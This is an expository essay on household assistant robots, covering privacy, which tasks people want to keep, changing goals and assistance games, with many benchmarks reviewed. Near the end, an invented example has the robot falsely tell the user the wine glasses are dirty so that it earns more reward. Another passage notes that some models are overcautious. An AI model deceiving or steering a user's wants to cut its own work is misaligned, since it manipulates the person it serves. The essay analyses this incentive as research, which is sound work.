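A small experiment suggests that Bob could not reliably infer what Alice considers private by watching what she hides. *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors in a Home* (Caine, Šabanović and Carter, 2012) describes a study of 18 people aged 69 to 88 in a house used for research. The researchers asked each person to imagine being monitored by a caregiver and to prepare a surprise party for that caregiver. Six people had a camera on the wall, six had a robot that stayed still, and six had a robot that followed them around. Both robots carried a visible camera.

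Four of the six people with the wall camera took steps to protect the secret, compared with one of six in each robot group. They covered the camera, turned their backs to it, hung decorations in another room or chose their words carefully on the phone. The researchers had expected people to hide more from the robots.

Caine and colleagues call the difference significant at p = 0.057, but this is above the usual limit of 0.05 and comes from a one-sided test in the direction opposite to their prediction. A two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.11, so the study is weak evidence that people are less guarded around robots. It is better evidence that people who don't hide may still care about being watched, since some said hiding had never occurred to them and others assumed the caregiver couldn't be watching at that moment.

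On average, monitoring made people less comfortable with the idea of having sex or taking a shower, but more comfortable with exercising and dancing, perhaps because someone would notice if they fell. Similarly, ARIIA's research summary *privacy and safety* found that some older people accept surveillance if it lets them stay in their own homes, which they consider more private than living in a care facility.

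Alice may have agreed to NEO's cameras when she bought it, but her flatmate and the friend who comes to dinner haven't. Butler and colleagues didn't study people near the robot, but they doubt that knowing about the filter would be enough to put those people at ease. Alice can also steer NEO herself from anywhere in the world, so no stranger has to see the flat, but she could then watch her flatmate.

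One solution is to keep Bob out of the dining room while guests are there. He could bring the two plates and the glass to the door and hand them to Alice. If each of the three handovers adds 4 steps, the job takes 72 steps instead of 60, and the speedup falls from 0.67 to 0.39 (again with invented numbers). If he lays the table before the guests arrive, the rule adds no steps.

### Whether language models notice what is private

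Nobody can list every private object in a home in advance, so designers may hope that the model controlling the robot will recognise them. In *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a modified version of VirtualHome, the simulator behind Watch-And-Help, to test 12 models that work with both images and text.

In one test, the model watched someone hide an object or ask for it to be kept private. Another person, who didn't know about this, then asked for everything on the desk to be moved. The model had to select all the suitable actions from three options. Two moved harmless things, and the third touched the private object. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave exactly the right answer 51 percent of the time, or 46 percent without extended reasoning. No other model exceeded 30 percent, and random guessing would score 14 percent.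 Several stronger models have come out since, so these figures may understate what a robot could do now.

The best model's caution made it somewhat less helpful. It selected 77 percent of the harmless actions, while Gemini 3 Flash, which often moved the private object too, selected 87 percent. Wang and colleagues found that some models were overcautious elsewhere too, knocking at the door of an empty office or putting off cleaning it.

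A robot may have to look closely at a document to recognise that it is private. Most models found far more of the sensitive items in cluttered scenes when given close-up views. But if the robot has to read a letter to find out that it is private, it has already intruded. The householder would do better to mark the drawer where such letters are kept as off limits.

The earlier benchmark by Shen and colleagues shows that a model can pick the right action from a list and still plan a wrong one. They gave 16 models written descriptions of similar scenes. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort chose a suitable action from three options every time, but its own plans for clearing the desk disturbed the private object in 78 percent of trials. A designer should therefore test what the helper does, since its answers about what it ought to do can make it look much better than it is. Both benchmarks reflect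 a narrow view of what is suitable, because the same five researchers, who were familiar with American norms, rated how appropriate the actions were.

Shen and colleagues also included emergencies, such as a cry for help from a neighbouring flat. Most models chose the action that put safety first in at least 95 percent of these cases. Bob would fail this test if he followed a rule never to pass on what he sees or hears. If Alice falls in the bathroom, she will probably want him to open the door and call an ambulance, even though he isn't allowed in there to clean.

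## Leaving people the tasks they want to do themselves

Bob can be quick, tidy and discreet and still do something that Alice was looking forward to doing. A goal of having a plate on the dinner table is met whoever carries it there. Of Watch-And-Help's 30 predicate types, only HOLD(Alice, book) and SIT(Alice, sofa) refer to the person, and even these specify only her final state, so Bob can still bring the book to the sofa for her. PARTNR reserves some actions for the person because the robot can't perform them, not because she wants to do them.

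The best planner that Puig and colleagues tested leaves Alice one job at a time. When given her true goal, it drops the predicate she is about to work on from its options, so that they don't both do it. It may still take any of the others, even one she was saving for last.

### When saving time leaves Alice worse off

Take the invented case in which Alice needs 100 steps to lay the table alone and 60 with Bob, and suppose that Bob places two of the three objects. He saves her 40 steps. If placing each of those objects herself is worth v steps to her, his help is worth

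40 − 2v

steps. It breaks even at v = 20. At v = 25 she is 10 steps worse off than if Bob had stayed out of the dining room, and the speedup is still 0.67.

The value can also be negative. If Alice dislikes the job enough to wait 10 extra steps to avoid handling each object, Bob's help is worth 60 steps, and the speedup understates how much he helped.

She may also care about one object much more than the others. Suppose that placing the wine glass herself is worth 30 steps to her and each plate only 2 (again invented):

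| Bob places | Steps | Speedup | Value of the acts Alice gives up | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| one plate and the glass | 60 | 0.67 | 32 | 92 |
| both plates | 65 | 0.54 | 4 | 69 |

The second row has the higher speedup, but Alice is much better off with the third. A designer can correct the ranking by replacing the number of steps in the reward with the total cost. The reward is then 1 − 0.004 × 92 = 0.63 for the second row and 0.72 for the third, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 originally. This requires a log of who placed what and a value for each job, which someone has to find out.

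### Four reasons for wanting to do it oneself

The same value of 30 steps can stand for quite different wants, and they call for different kinds of help.

| Reason | What Alice loses if Bob lays the table | What Bob can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | The pleasure of laying it | The parts she finds dull, such as the washing-up |
| Control | The choice of what goes where | Carry what she points to, and stop when she tells him |
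| Keeping a skill | Practice | Wait while she tries, and step in if she gets stuck |
| The meaning of the act | Having laid it for her guests herself | Fetch things for her to put out |

If Alice enjoys the work, the score is wrong to penalize every step. She may be happy to spend an unhurried half hour setting the table, and then a shorter episode is no better for her, even if she places everything herself.

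Control is easier to preserve than skill, because Alice can have it without touching a plate. Bob can ask before moving each object and do as she says. But this would do little to preserve her skill. If she says yes every evening, she might find the job harder after a year. The loss from any one dinner is tiny, so a reward calculated from one episode at a time won't capture it. A designer would have to make the reward depend on how often she has practised lately.

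Bob has the least room to take over a task when Alice wants to do it herself because it means something to her. If she wants to lay the table for her daughter's birthday, having Bob do it faster and more neatly isn't a substitute, and she may want to do it even if she finds it difficult.

### The chores people gladly hand over

For much housework none of these reasons applies, and people simply want it done. In the survey behind BEHAVIOR-1K, Li and colleagues asked Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to rate activities from 1 to 10 by how much they wanted a robot to do each one for them. The survey covered 2,090 activities, each rated 50 times. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor and cleaning the bathtub were rated highest, and recreation such as playing games was rated lowest.

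The average score was 5.16, slightly below the scale's midpoint of 5.5, so enthusiasm was far from widespread. Li and colleagues then built the benchmark mostly from the 909 highest-scoring activities. This is a sensible way to choose work for a robot, but it means that a helper tested on the benchmark will seldom be given an activity that people would rather do themselves.

The survey probably understates how much people want to do themselves. Before surveying anyone, the researchers removed activities that their simulator or goal language couldn't handle, including reading a book and anything involving other people or live animals, so respondents weren't asked whether they wanted a robot to read to their children or play with the dog. The researchers also rejected respondents whose ratings barely varied across 50 activities. This filters out people who click without reading, but it would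 also exclude someone who wanted a robot to do nothing.

Bob also can't infer what Alice wants from an average score. An average of 5 may mean that everyone was lukewarm, or that half the respondents answered 1 and the other half 9. The questions also covered whole activities, so a respondent couldn't say that she would like to cook a big dinner herself and have the robot wash up. The scores are still useful as a first guess in a new household. For example, Bob could offer to scrub the bathroom floor on his first day, but wait to be asked before helping with the dinner table.

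### Control when people depend on a robot

Only 5.74 percent of the survey's respondents reported a disability. People who can't lay a table unaided have more to gain from a robot, and researchers studying assistive arms have asked them how much of the work they want the arm to do by itself.

*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012), by Kim and colleagues, reports on ten people with spinal cord injuries who trained with a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. They used it to pick objects up and put them down elsewhere, much as a placement goal requires, either steering the arm manually or supervising it while it worked autonomously. According to *AMiCUS 2.0*, which describes a later system for people paralysed in all four limbs, Kim and colleagues found that users accepted purely autonomous systems less readily than semi-autonomous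 ones. *AMiCUS 2.0* attributes this to the freedom users lose when the system fixes which actions are possible and how to perform them. However, *AMiCUS 2.0* itself argues for direct control, and ten users are too few to settle the matter.

Similarly, *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* cites earlier findings that greater autonomy made assistive robots more successful and efficient but weakened people's sense of control. Speedup would measure the gain in efficiency but not the weaker sense of control.

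How much control someone wants can change from day to day. In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, one participant preferred to steer the arm manually because it felt more independent, but would let the computer take over when ill or unable to move well. Others liked automatic movement as a backup for when they got stuck, but didn't want it on all the time. Some were pleased that it would save them time and frustration, and no participant found it intimidating to see the arm move by itself.

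People who use robots to eat don't always prefer a fully autonomous one. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, found signs that people with milder mobility limitations expected more of the robot, perhaps because they could more easily compare it with their own hands. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025) describes tests of a feeding robot outside the laboratory. Six people fed themselves with the robot in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room, and one ate ten meals with it at home over five days. The researchers concluded that problems will arise in such places, and that users can overcome them if they can vary how much the robot does by itself.

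A robot lets some people act for themselves. *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm* studied people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. Above all, they hoped to do things for themselves again, including private things such as scratching an itch or wiping away saliva. Of these users, 71 percent used the arm several times a day. The study was too small to compare different groups of patients.

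This complicates the log of who placed what. If Alice steers a robot arm to put down the wine glass, a program that checks which hand held the glass will log the robot as having placed it, but Alice may well feel that she laid the table. The log should record who chose and directed the action.

These studies provide evidence mainly about control, and much less about enjoyment or meaning. They are also about people who would otherwise depend on a carer, so they are weaker evidence about someone who could lay the table without help.

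### Helping only where someone is unable

In *Smart Help*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed a helper meant to leave people the tasks they can manage. They object to assistive robots that take over everything, because people then lose chances to practise and may think less of themselves.

The simulated person cooks a potato, tidies a room or makes coffee. Six numbers describe her abilities: how high she can reach, how much weight she can lift, and how well she can open, close, switch on and switch off things. The helper watches her and estimates her current goal and these six numbers. During training, it earns 20 points for each of her goals that it completes, but loses 30 if she could have completed that goal herself. It also loses 0.12 points for each normal step and 20 for leaving the whole task unfinished.

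In an invented example, Alice can carry plates but can't reach the wine glasses, and Bob needs 10 steps to place each object. Placing a glass for her earns him 20 − 1.2 = 18.8 points. Placing a plate earns him 20 − 30 − 1.2 = −11.2 points, so he leaves the plates to her.

Cao and colleagues introduced two measures of whether help was needed. Helping Necessity is the share of the goals the helper completed that the person couldn't have completed alone. It is averaged over all episodes, with a failed task counting as zero. Helping Rate is how often the helper steps in when the person needs help.

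| Helper | Success rate | Helping Necessity | Helping Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the 30-point penalty | 0.488 | 0.455 | 0.496 |
| Penalty added late in training | 0.483 | 0.498 | 0.506 |
| Penalty from the start | 0.181 | 0.193 | 0.200 |
| Planner told the true goal | 0.593 | 0.610 | 0.678 |

Adding the penalty late in training made the helper somewhat more selective and barely reduced the number of tasks finished. In one episode, the person couldn't open the microwave. The helper trained without the penalty opened it and later switched it off for her, while the one trained with the late penalty opened it and left the rest to her. When the penalty applied from the start, the helper never learned to be of much use.

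The necessity figures are hard to interpret. By the printed formula, Helping Necessity can't be higher than the success rate, because failed tasks add nothing to it. But it is higher in three of the four rows, so Cao and colleagues must have calculated it some other way. The planner in the last row also scored best on necessity without any penalty for unneeded help, so guessing the goal well may matter more to this measure than holding back does.

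We can learn little from the test about someone like Alice, who can do the whole job. Cao and colleagues excluded the seven combinations of task and ability in which the person could finish alone, and tested the other fourteen. In the excluded cases, a considerate helper may do best to keep out of the way. The program also calculates the 30-point penalty from the person's abilities alone, although Cao and colleagues say it represents her emotions, and no real person reported how the help felt.

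### Giving Alice more options

A helper could instead try to increase what Alice is able to bring about, without guessing which of those things she wants. Researchers call this empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as

max I(next n actions; state n steps later)

where I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much the actions reveal about the resulting state, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing those actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Suppose Alice can arrange her table in 8 ways within the next n steps, which is 3 bits. If Bob takes the wine glass down from the high shelf and puts it beside her, she can arrange the table in 16 ways, or 4 bits. She can now put the glass on the table herself, or decide against it.

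Bringing things within reach suits someone who wants control, but the measure depends only on which states Alice can reach. If Bob lays the whole table, she can still clear it and lay it again, so he may not have reduced her options. But she didn't get to lay it herself in the first place, and the measure doesn't count that loss.

Puig and colleagues used a rough version of the idea as a baseline for NOPA. The baseline doesn't calculate mutual information. At each step it draws 20 possible goals at random, all equally likely, plans how Alice might reach each one, and works on the intermediate step that appears in the most plans. Its speedup was low, and they concluded that a helper has to infer the person's goal to be effective. That is a fair conclusion about saving time, but they measured only speed, so their test can't show whether the baseline left people more of what they wanted to do.

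NOPA also sometimes leaves the last step to the person, but for a different reason. When it is unsure whether the plates belong on the dining table or the coffee table, it hands them to the person to avoid putting them in the wrong place. Alice then gets to lay the table because Bob is uncertain. Once he is sure where the plates go, he may put them there himself.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied empowerment to language models that suggest code as someone types. They reason that a programmer has little influence over the future while typing predictable code, so their assistant learns to write that code and stop before the next real decision. To make training examples, they cut a finished program at a random point and keep the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a total probability above a threshold.

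A household version could work the same way. Suppose Alice has put down one plate, and Bob thinks she is 90 percent likely to fetch a second and then equally likely to choose a wine glass or a water glass. With a threshold of 0.8, Bob may fetch the second plate. The probability that she will fetch the plate and then a particular glass is only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so he stops after the plate and leaves the choice of glass to her.

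Ellis and colleagues had 18 programmers compare their empowering assistant with the same model without the special training, limited to suggestions of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each programmer spent 25 minutes on a problem alone and then 15 minutes with each assistant, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would enjoy using more, 78 percent chose the empowering assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and people accepted 8.08 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.18 percent of the other's.

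Multiplying these figures gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person with the empowering assistant and 21 with the other, so people preferred the assistant whose help they accepted less often. They may have liked making more of the decisions themselves, being interrupted less, or the effect of training on code. The study can't separate these explanations. It also covered only competition-style programming puzzles, where few people care about typing a particular line themselves.

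Rituals are among the most predictable things people do at home, but they may also be what people would least like to hand over. If Alice puts out her grandmother's plates the same way every Sunday, Bob can predict each movement, and a helper trained like this would put them out for her.

### Why inability is a poor guide to unwillingness

Smart Help treats ability as the test of whether help is welcome. Comparing it with what Alice wants gives four cases:

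| | Alice wants to do it herself | Alice would gladly hand it over |
|---|---|---|
| **She can do it** | Smart Help leaves it to her, as she wishes. | Smart Help leaves it to her, and she is stuck with it. |
| **She can't do it** | Smart Help does it for her, though she might prefer help to do it herself. | Smart Help does it for her, as she wishes. |

It is very common for people to want help with chores they can do themselves. In the BEHAVIOR-1K survey, 92.56 percent of respondents reported no disability, and the work they most wanted robots to do included scrubbing floors, which most of them could presumably do. A helper that lost points for every job its owner could manage would leave most of these people with chores they wanted it to do.

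The lower left case is probably rarer, but it affects the people who depend most on robots. The people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis couldn't drink or put on their glasses without help, and they wanted a robotic arm they could direct themselves. Similarly, Bob can often remove the obstacle and leave the rest to Alice, for example by taking the glass down from the shelf so that she can put it on the table herself.

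Choosing a helper's tasks by what a person cannot do works best when the person wants to practise a skill or stay independent, as did the wheelchair user who would switch to automatic control only when ill. It works worst for housework that people do only because somebody has to. A designer therefore needs to record what Alice is willing to hand over separately from what she can do. Bob can still use the estimate of her abilities to decide what kind of help to offer with the jobs she keeps.

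Willingness is harder to estimate by watching. If Alice always scrubs the bathroom floor, Bob can't tell whether she likes doing it or has never had anyone to do it for her. Asking her is easier, since many such preferences last for months and she can state them for whole groups of jobs. "Do the cleaning, but leave the cooking to me" covers hundreds of the activities in the survey. In the running example, she only has to say that she'll take care of the glass. Bob then puts out the two plates, and they finish in 65 steps instead of 60.

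## Responding when the person's goal changes midway

Suppose Alice and Bob are halfway through laying the table when Alice decides she would rather drink water. She still wants the two plates, but with a water glass instead of a wine glass. Watch-And-Help has no way to record this change, because it scores the whole episode against the list Alice had at the start. The episode scores 0.76 if Bob ignores her and puts out the wine glass at step 60, but it counts as a failure and scores −1 if he brings a water glass instead.

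A designer can express the change by giving each list a starting time. If g_t is the list Alice holds at step t, the reward becomes

R = Σ [ 𝟙(s^t satisfies g_t) − 0.004 ]

and the episode ends when the home first matches the list she holds at that moment. In a simulator this costs almost nothing, because a program decides when the list changes. In a home, Bob has to work out that it has changed from what Alice does or says.

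### Four cases that look alike

Bob has already put a wine glass on the table. At step 30 he sees Alice take a water glass from the cupboard. At least four things could explain it:

| What has happened | Bob's earlier evidence | What to do with the wine glass |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong first guess.** Alice wanted water all along. | He misread it. | Put it back. |
| **Goal revealed gradually.** She wants both glasses. | It was right but incomplete. | Leave it. |
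| **Changed mind.** She wanted wine until a moment ago. | It is out of date about the glass but still right about the plates. | Put it back. |
| **Interruption.** The water is for a plumber who has just arrived. | It is still right. | Leave it and carry on. |

If Bob mistakes an interruption for a change of mind, he clears away a glass that Alice will want again in a minute. Bob should take the same action now whether he guessed wrong about what Alice wanted or she changed her mind, but he should doubt how he reads her only if he guessed wrong.

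### How NOPA revises its guesses

NOPA, the online helper that Puig and colleagues built, deals mainly with the first two cases. It keeps 20 guesses, each with a possible goal and a plan for how Alice would pursue it over the next 15 steps. When Alice acts, NOPA drops every guess whose plan doesn't contain that action. When no guesses are left, or the 15 steps have passed, a neural network proposes 20 new goals and a planner works out a plan for each.

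In one episode, Alice was laying a table for three. At step 2 she walked towards the dishwasher, and NOPA dropped the goals that involved apples or salmon because those were elsewhere. At step 8 she picked up a fork. NOPA then assigned a high probability to her laying at least one place, and the helper went to get a plate. At step 10 she walked to the kitchen table, which showed where the plates should go. The number of places became clear only as she fetched more items.

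Bob replaces all his guesses about Alice's goal at least every 15 steps, so he can't spend 100 steps growing more certain that she wants wine. This should help when she changes her mind. But the network that proposes new goals uses only the initial and current states of the home, so a wine glass already on the table still counts as evidence for wine, even if Alice has just decided against it. Relying on the state of the home is useful after an interruption. If Alice stops to answer the door, Bob may eliminate every guess, but the half-laid table will suggest her old goal again.

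The formal model behind NOPA allows goals to change. It includes a probability p(g′ | s, g, a_H, s′) that goal g becomes g′ when the helper takes action a_H and the home goes from state s to s′, so the helper's own action can affect what Alice wants. In a test with ten people playing Alice, NOPA's speedup was not significantly different from its speedup when a program played her, which supports its ability to work out a fixed goal from human behaviour. But each episode of the benchmark has a single goal from beginning to end, so its results don't show how well NOPA recovers when the goal changes.

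### How quickly to believe in a change

A helper can also keep a running probability for each goal instead of dropping guesses outright. Suppose Bob considers only two goals, the old one with wine and the new one with water, and gives the old one a probability of 0.99. Alice then switches, and each of her next actions is four times as likely under the new goal as under the old. (These numbers, and the others in this calculation, are invented.)

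If Bob assumes that her goal never changes, he multiplies the odds of the new goal by four after each action. The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 64 to 99 after three actions. The new goal becomes more likely only after the fourth, when the odds are 256 to 99.

If Bob allows a 5 percent chance that Alice switches at each step, in either direction, he first adjusts the probability p of the new goal:

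p′ = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)

He then multiplies the odds by four as before. The first adjustment alone raises p from 0.01 to 0.059.

| Actions since the change | New goal, if goals never change | New goal, with 5% switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

The switching filter needs two actions, while the fixed filter needs four. If Bob starts with a probability of 0.9999 on the old goal, the fixed filter needs seven and the switching filter still needs two. So with the fixed filter, the longer Alice has behaved consistently, the longer Bob takes to notice that her goal has changed.

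The switching filter also produces more false alarms than a fixed one. Suppose that an action pointing to water has a probability of 0.8 if Alice has switched and 0.2 if she hasn't. While she still wants wine, one action in five then misleads Bob. Two misleading actions in a row are enough to make the switching filter favor water, and the chance that her next two both mislead is 1 in 25. A fixed filter at 0.99 would need four in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 625. Over a dinner of 60 actions, a run of two or more misleading ones occurs about twice on average, so Bob would wrongly conclude about twice that Alice wanted water if he used the switching filter.

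A 5 percent chance of switching per step is also implausibly high for laying a table, since it implies three changes of mind in 60 steps. If Alice changes her mind at about one dinner in twenty, the rate is closer to 0.0008 per step. At that rate, Bob needs four actions before he reacts if he starts at 0.99 confidence, the same as with no switching. If he starts at 0.9999, he needs five, compared with seven with no switching. A realistic rate therefore mainly protects him from extreme overconfidence and barely changes how fast he reacts when he is only fairly sure.

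While Bob is unsure of Alice's goal, he can limit the harm from both errors by starting with what helps under either goal. He can fetch the plates, which she wants in both cases, and leave the glass until her actions make her goal clearer.

### When the helper doesn't update

The Watch-And-Help planner with a random goal, which clashed with Alice over the wine glass, never revised that goal. Conflicts were most common in tasks involving groceries or setting the table, occurring in 65 percent of those episodes and 40 percent of episodes overall. Puig and colleagues conclude that Bob should treat Alice's corrections of his actions as a sign that he has the wrong goal.

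In another 90 trials, 12 people played Alice with one of three helpers. With the wrong-goal helper, people succeeded more often than the program that normally plays her, because they left the disputed object until last. This tactic works because the benchmark ends the episode as soon as Alice puts the glass down, before Bob can take it away. In a real home, Bob could still put the glass in the dishwasher afterward.

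These figures are only a rough guide to what happens after a change of mind, because a random goal may have nothing in common with Alice's, whereas an old goal usually shares most of its predicates with the new one. If she switches from wine to water and Bob keeps following the old goal, he brings one unwanted glass but doesn't undo anything she does. If she decides to eat at the coffee table instead, he may carry every plate back to the dinner table.

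### Saying it aloud

Alice could save Bob the guesswork by saying "water instead, please". The robot then has to hear her while it is working, decide what to do with the job in progress, and do something different.

*VITA-E* (2025) describes a robot that can listen and speak while it moves. Its developers created training examples of interruptions by inserting a new request, such as "Stop!", at random points in recorded sequences of actions.

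*CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fits new requests into a household task already under way. The system breaks the task into subtasks and marks whether the robot may interrupt each one immediately, only at the next safe point, or not at all. If a request is unclear about the action or the place, the robot asks and offers a few possible answers. The system then looks for a part of the plan that already takes the robot to the right place, and a language model chooses where in that part the new subtasks fit best. For example, if the robot is about to go to the kitchen, it can do an extra kitchen job on the same trip.

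The system was tested on 120 written household scenarios, in each of which a new request arrives during a task. Its decision matched the benchmark's answer 74.2 percent of the time, 30 percentage points more than the best method that rewrites the plan. Its lead was only 15 points over a simpler method, in which a language model chose directly and matched the answer 59.2 percent of the time. On a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, the system interrupted the work at the right moment in every trial.

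CIRRA handles interruptions and gradually revealed goals better than changes of mind. Unless a new request is an emergency, CIRRA keeps every existing subtask in its original order and only adds new ones. This works well for a request like "Bring the plumber some water", but "Water instead of wine" requires the robot to delete a subtask, and the procedure for inserting new ones has no step for that.

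Even when the new instruction is clear, the robot may carry on with the old one. *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 vision-language-action models on a simulated robot arm. The researchers changed the instruction as the arm approached an object, after it had grasped or lifted the object, or on the way to the destination. The models succeeded in 95.8 percent of the original object-handling tasks, but in 1.6 percent when the new instruction named a different object partway through.

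The models often finished the old task before turning to the new one. Their response also depended on the arm's position, so part of the difficulty is physical. If Bob is holding a wine glass when Alice asks him to put it on the coffee table, he can keep holding it and change direction. If she asks for a water glass instead, he has to put the wine glass down first. Jiang and colleagues tried a simple script that opens the gripper and moves the arm back to its starting position before the model continues. Success rose from 2 to 38 percent for one model and from 8 to 48 percent for another, but the script sometimes moved objects that should have stayed still, and opening the gripper would drop a wine glass held in mid-air.

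Jiang and colleagues warn that reaching the new goal doesn't prove the robot responded to the new instruction. So they restored some runs to the moment of the change and continued them twice, once with each instruction, to see whether the instruction made any difference. They also recorded whether the new goal was ever true, whether it stayed true for ten observations in a row, and whether it was true at the end. Watch-And-Help's score corresponds to the first measure, so a robot could pass by meeting the new goal for a single step.

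A robot that reacts to every remark would be no better than one that ignores a change in the task. *One Word, Different Action* (2026) tests whether a robot changes its decision when new wording changes the task and keeps the same decision when it doesn't.

### Wants that vary from one round to the next

Over many dinners, Bob might learn how to follow Alice's changing wants without knowing in advance what each of her signals means. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a repeated assistance game in which the reward parameters θ can differ in every round. Each round has three steps:

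1. Alice learns what she wants this time, θ_t, and takes an action.
2. Bob sees her action but not θ_t, and responds with an action of his own.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, and both see it.

In a household version, Alice might put out a coaster when she wants wine, and Bob might bring a glass. He then learns how good the result was, but not how good it would have been with a different glass. Alice would have to score the result herself, perhaps by rating each dinner.

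Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the pair's total reward over T rounds with that of the best fixed pair of rules in hindsight. One rule tells Alice how to signal each want, and the other tells Bob how to answer each signal. The shortfall is

α × (total for the best pair of rules) − (total actually earned)

with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. They give learning methods for both players that keep this shortfall to roughly T^(3/4), leaving out factors for the number of available actions. If the players agree on a code beforehand, it falls to roughly √T. Over 10,000 rounds these are about 1,000 and 100, or 0.1 and 0.01 per round, so the pair gradually approaches at least 63 percent of the best possible total. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

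Bob can use Fixed-Share, which works much like the switching filter. It always leaves some weight on options that have done badly, so their weight can recover quickly if circumstances change. But here it tracks changes in what Alice's signals mean, because she signals what she currently wants in every round.

The guarantee requires Alice to follow a particular learning algorithm too, which real people won't do. It also covers only rounds in which each player acts once. If Alice changes her mind with two plates already on the table, the problem is harder, since Bob may have to undo some of his work. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer interactions under one preference to future work.

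They also assume that the whole sequence of wants is fixed before the first round, so nothing Bob does can affect it. They prove that this assumption matters with an example in which Alice may want wine, water or juice but has only two signals. In hindsight, some pair of rules would have got at least two thirds of the dinners right. But if her wants can react to the earlier rounds in the worst possible way, Alice and Bob can't expect to get more than half right, so they fall short of those rules by at least a sixth of the dinners, however long they practise. This is a worst case, since Alice isn't trying to defeat her helper, but helpers do affect what people want.

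### Whose goal counts

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, also named Alice, who tells an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, for her health. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has understood both requests correctly, so better inference can't settle which one it should follow.

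Their model lets θ change along with the state. The probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) says how likely the assistant's action a is to lead to a new state s′ and a new set of wants θ′. Sometimes one way of behaving is best under every θ the person could come to have. When there isn't one, somebody has to decide whose judgement counts, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding:

| Objective | Whose wants judge each step | Main weakness |
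|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at that step | It can pay to change her wants. |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Her earlier objections count for nothing. |
| Initial reward | Those she started with | It can lock her into them. |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | The assistant can't help her improve on them. |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her current ones, but the assistant may not affect how they develop | Often it may do little or nothing. |
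| Myopic reward | Her current ones, looking one step ahead | It can still influence her, and it plans badly. |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that set. |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Doing nothing may be all it allows. |

The reward with g_t at the start of this section uses Alice's current wants, so it has the first weakness. In an example with invented step counts, Bob has used 30 steps and needs 30 more to find a wine glass, but a water glass is 5 steps away. He spends 5 steps telling Alice that all the wine glasses are dirty, and she settles for water. The episode now ends at step 40 instead of step 60 and earns 0.84 instead of 0.76, whether or not he told the truth. Scoring Bob against her original list would remove the incentive to talk her out of the wine glass, but he would then have to bring one even if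 she had freely changed her mind.

A longer horizon can make influence more attractive. If water saves Bob 20 steps every evening, persuasion that takes him 100 steps makes up for itself after five evenings. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple case with two possible sets of wants and a permanent, predictable change between them. If the assistant can get more reward per step on average after the change, then the best policy for real-time reward over a long enough period will cause the change. Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably prevent this, because some influence, such as clickbait, increases reward immediately.

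One way to decide whether the assistant caused a change is to compare how the person's wants develop when it acts with how they would have developed if it had done nothing. This resembles the inaction baseline for side effects, and it is just as hard to apply in a home, where nobody knows what Alice would have wanted without Bob. It also doesn't separate good influence from bad. If Bob truthfully tells Alice that the wine has gone off, he changes what she wants, and she will probably be grateful.

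ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, avoids drawing that line. The assistant may act only in ways that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as its doing nothing. Among those, it must choose one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. If Alice might want wine or water, Bob can bring the plates, which both versions welcome, but he can't bring a glass if either version would mind finding the wrong one on the table. That is too cautious for choosing a drink, though it might suit a decision Alice would find hard to reverse.

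Carroll and colleagues use small examples and assume that the assistant already knows all the possible wants and how they change. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since even complete knowledge doesn't settle which wants the assistant should serve. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes count.

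For everyday housework, the most sensible default is for Bob to follow what Alice says she wants now. One exception is when she made an earlier request to bind herself later, such as "don't bring me a second glass, even if I ask". Another is when Bob prompted the change, especially if it saves him work, in which case he should check that she has the facts right before acting on it. To apply these exceptions, Bob needs a record of what Alice asked for and when, and of what he said and did before she changed her mind.

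## Keeping the helper uncertain about a richer reward

Most of the repairs so far need someone to choose a number, such as 15 steps for clearing the candles first or 60 for leaving the vase in its place. In an assistance game, the designer doesn't have to choose these numbers. She decides which kinds of things Alice might care about, and Bob has to learn their weights, the reward parameters θ, from Alice while he works for her.

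### Why an unsure helper asks and waits

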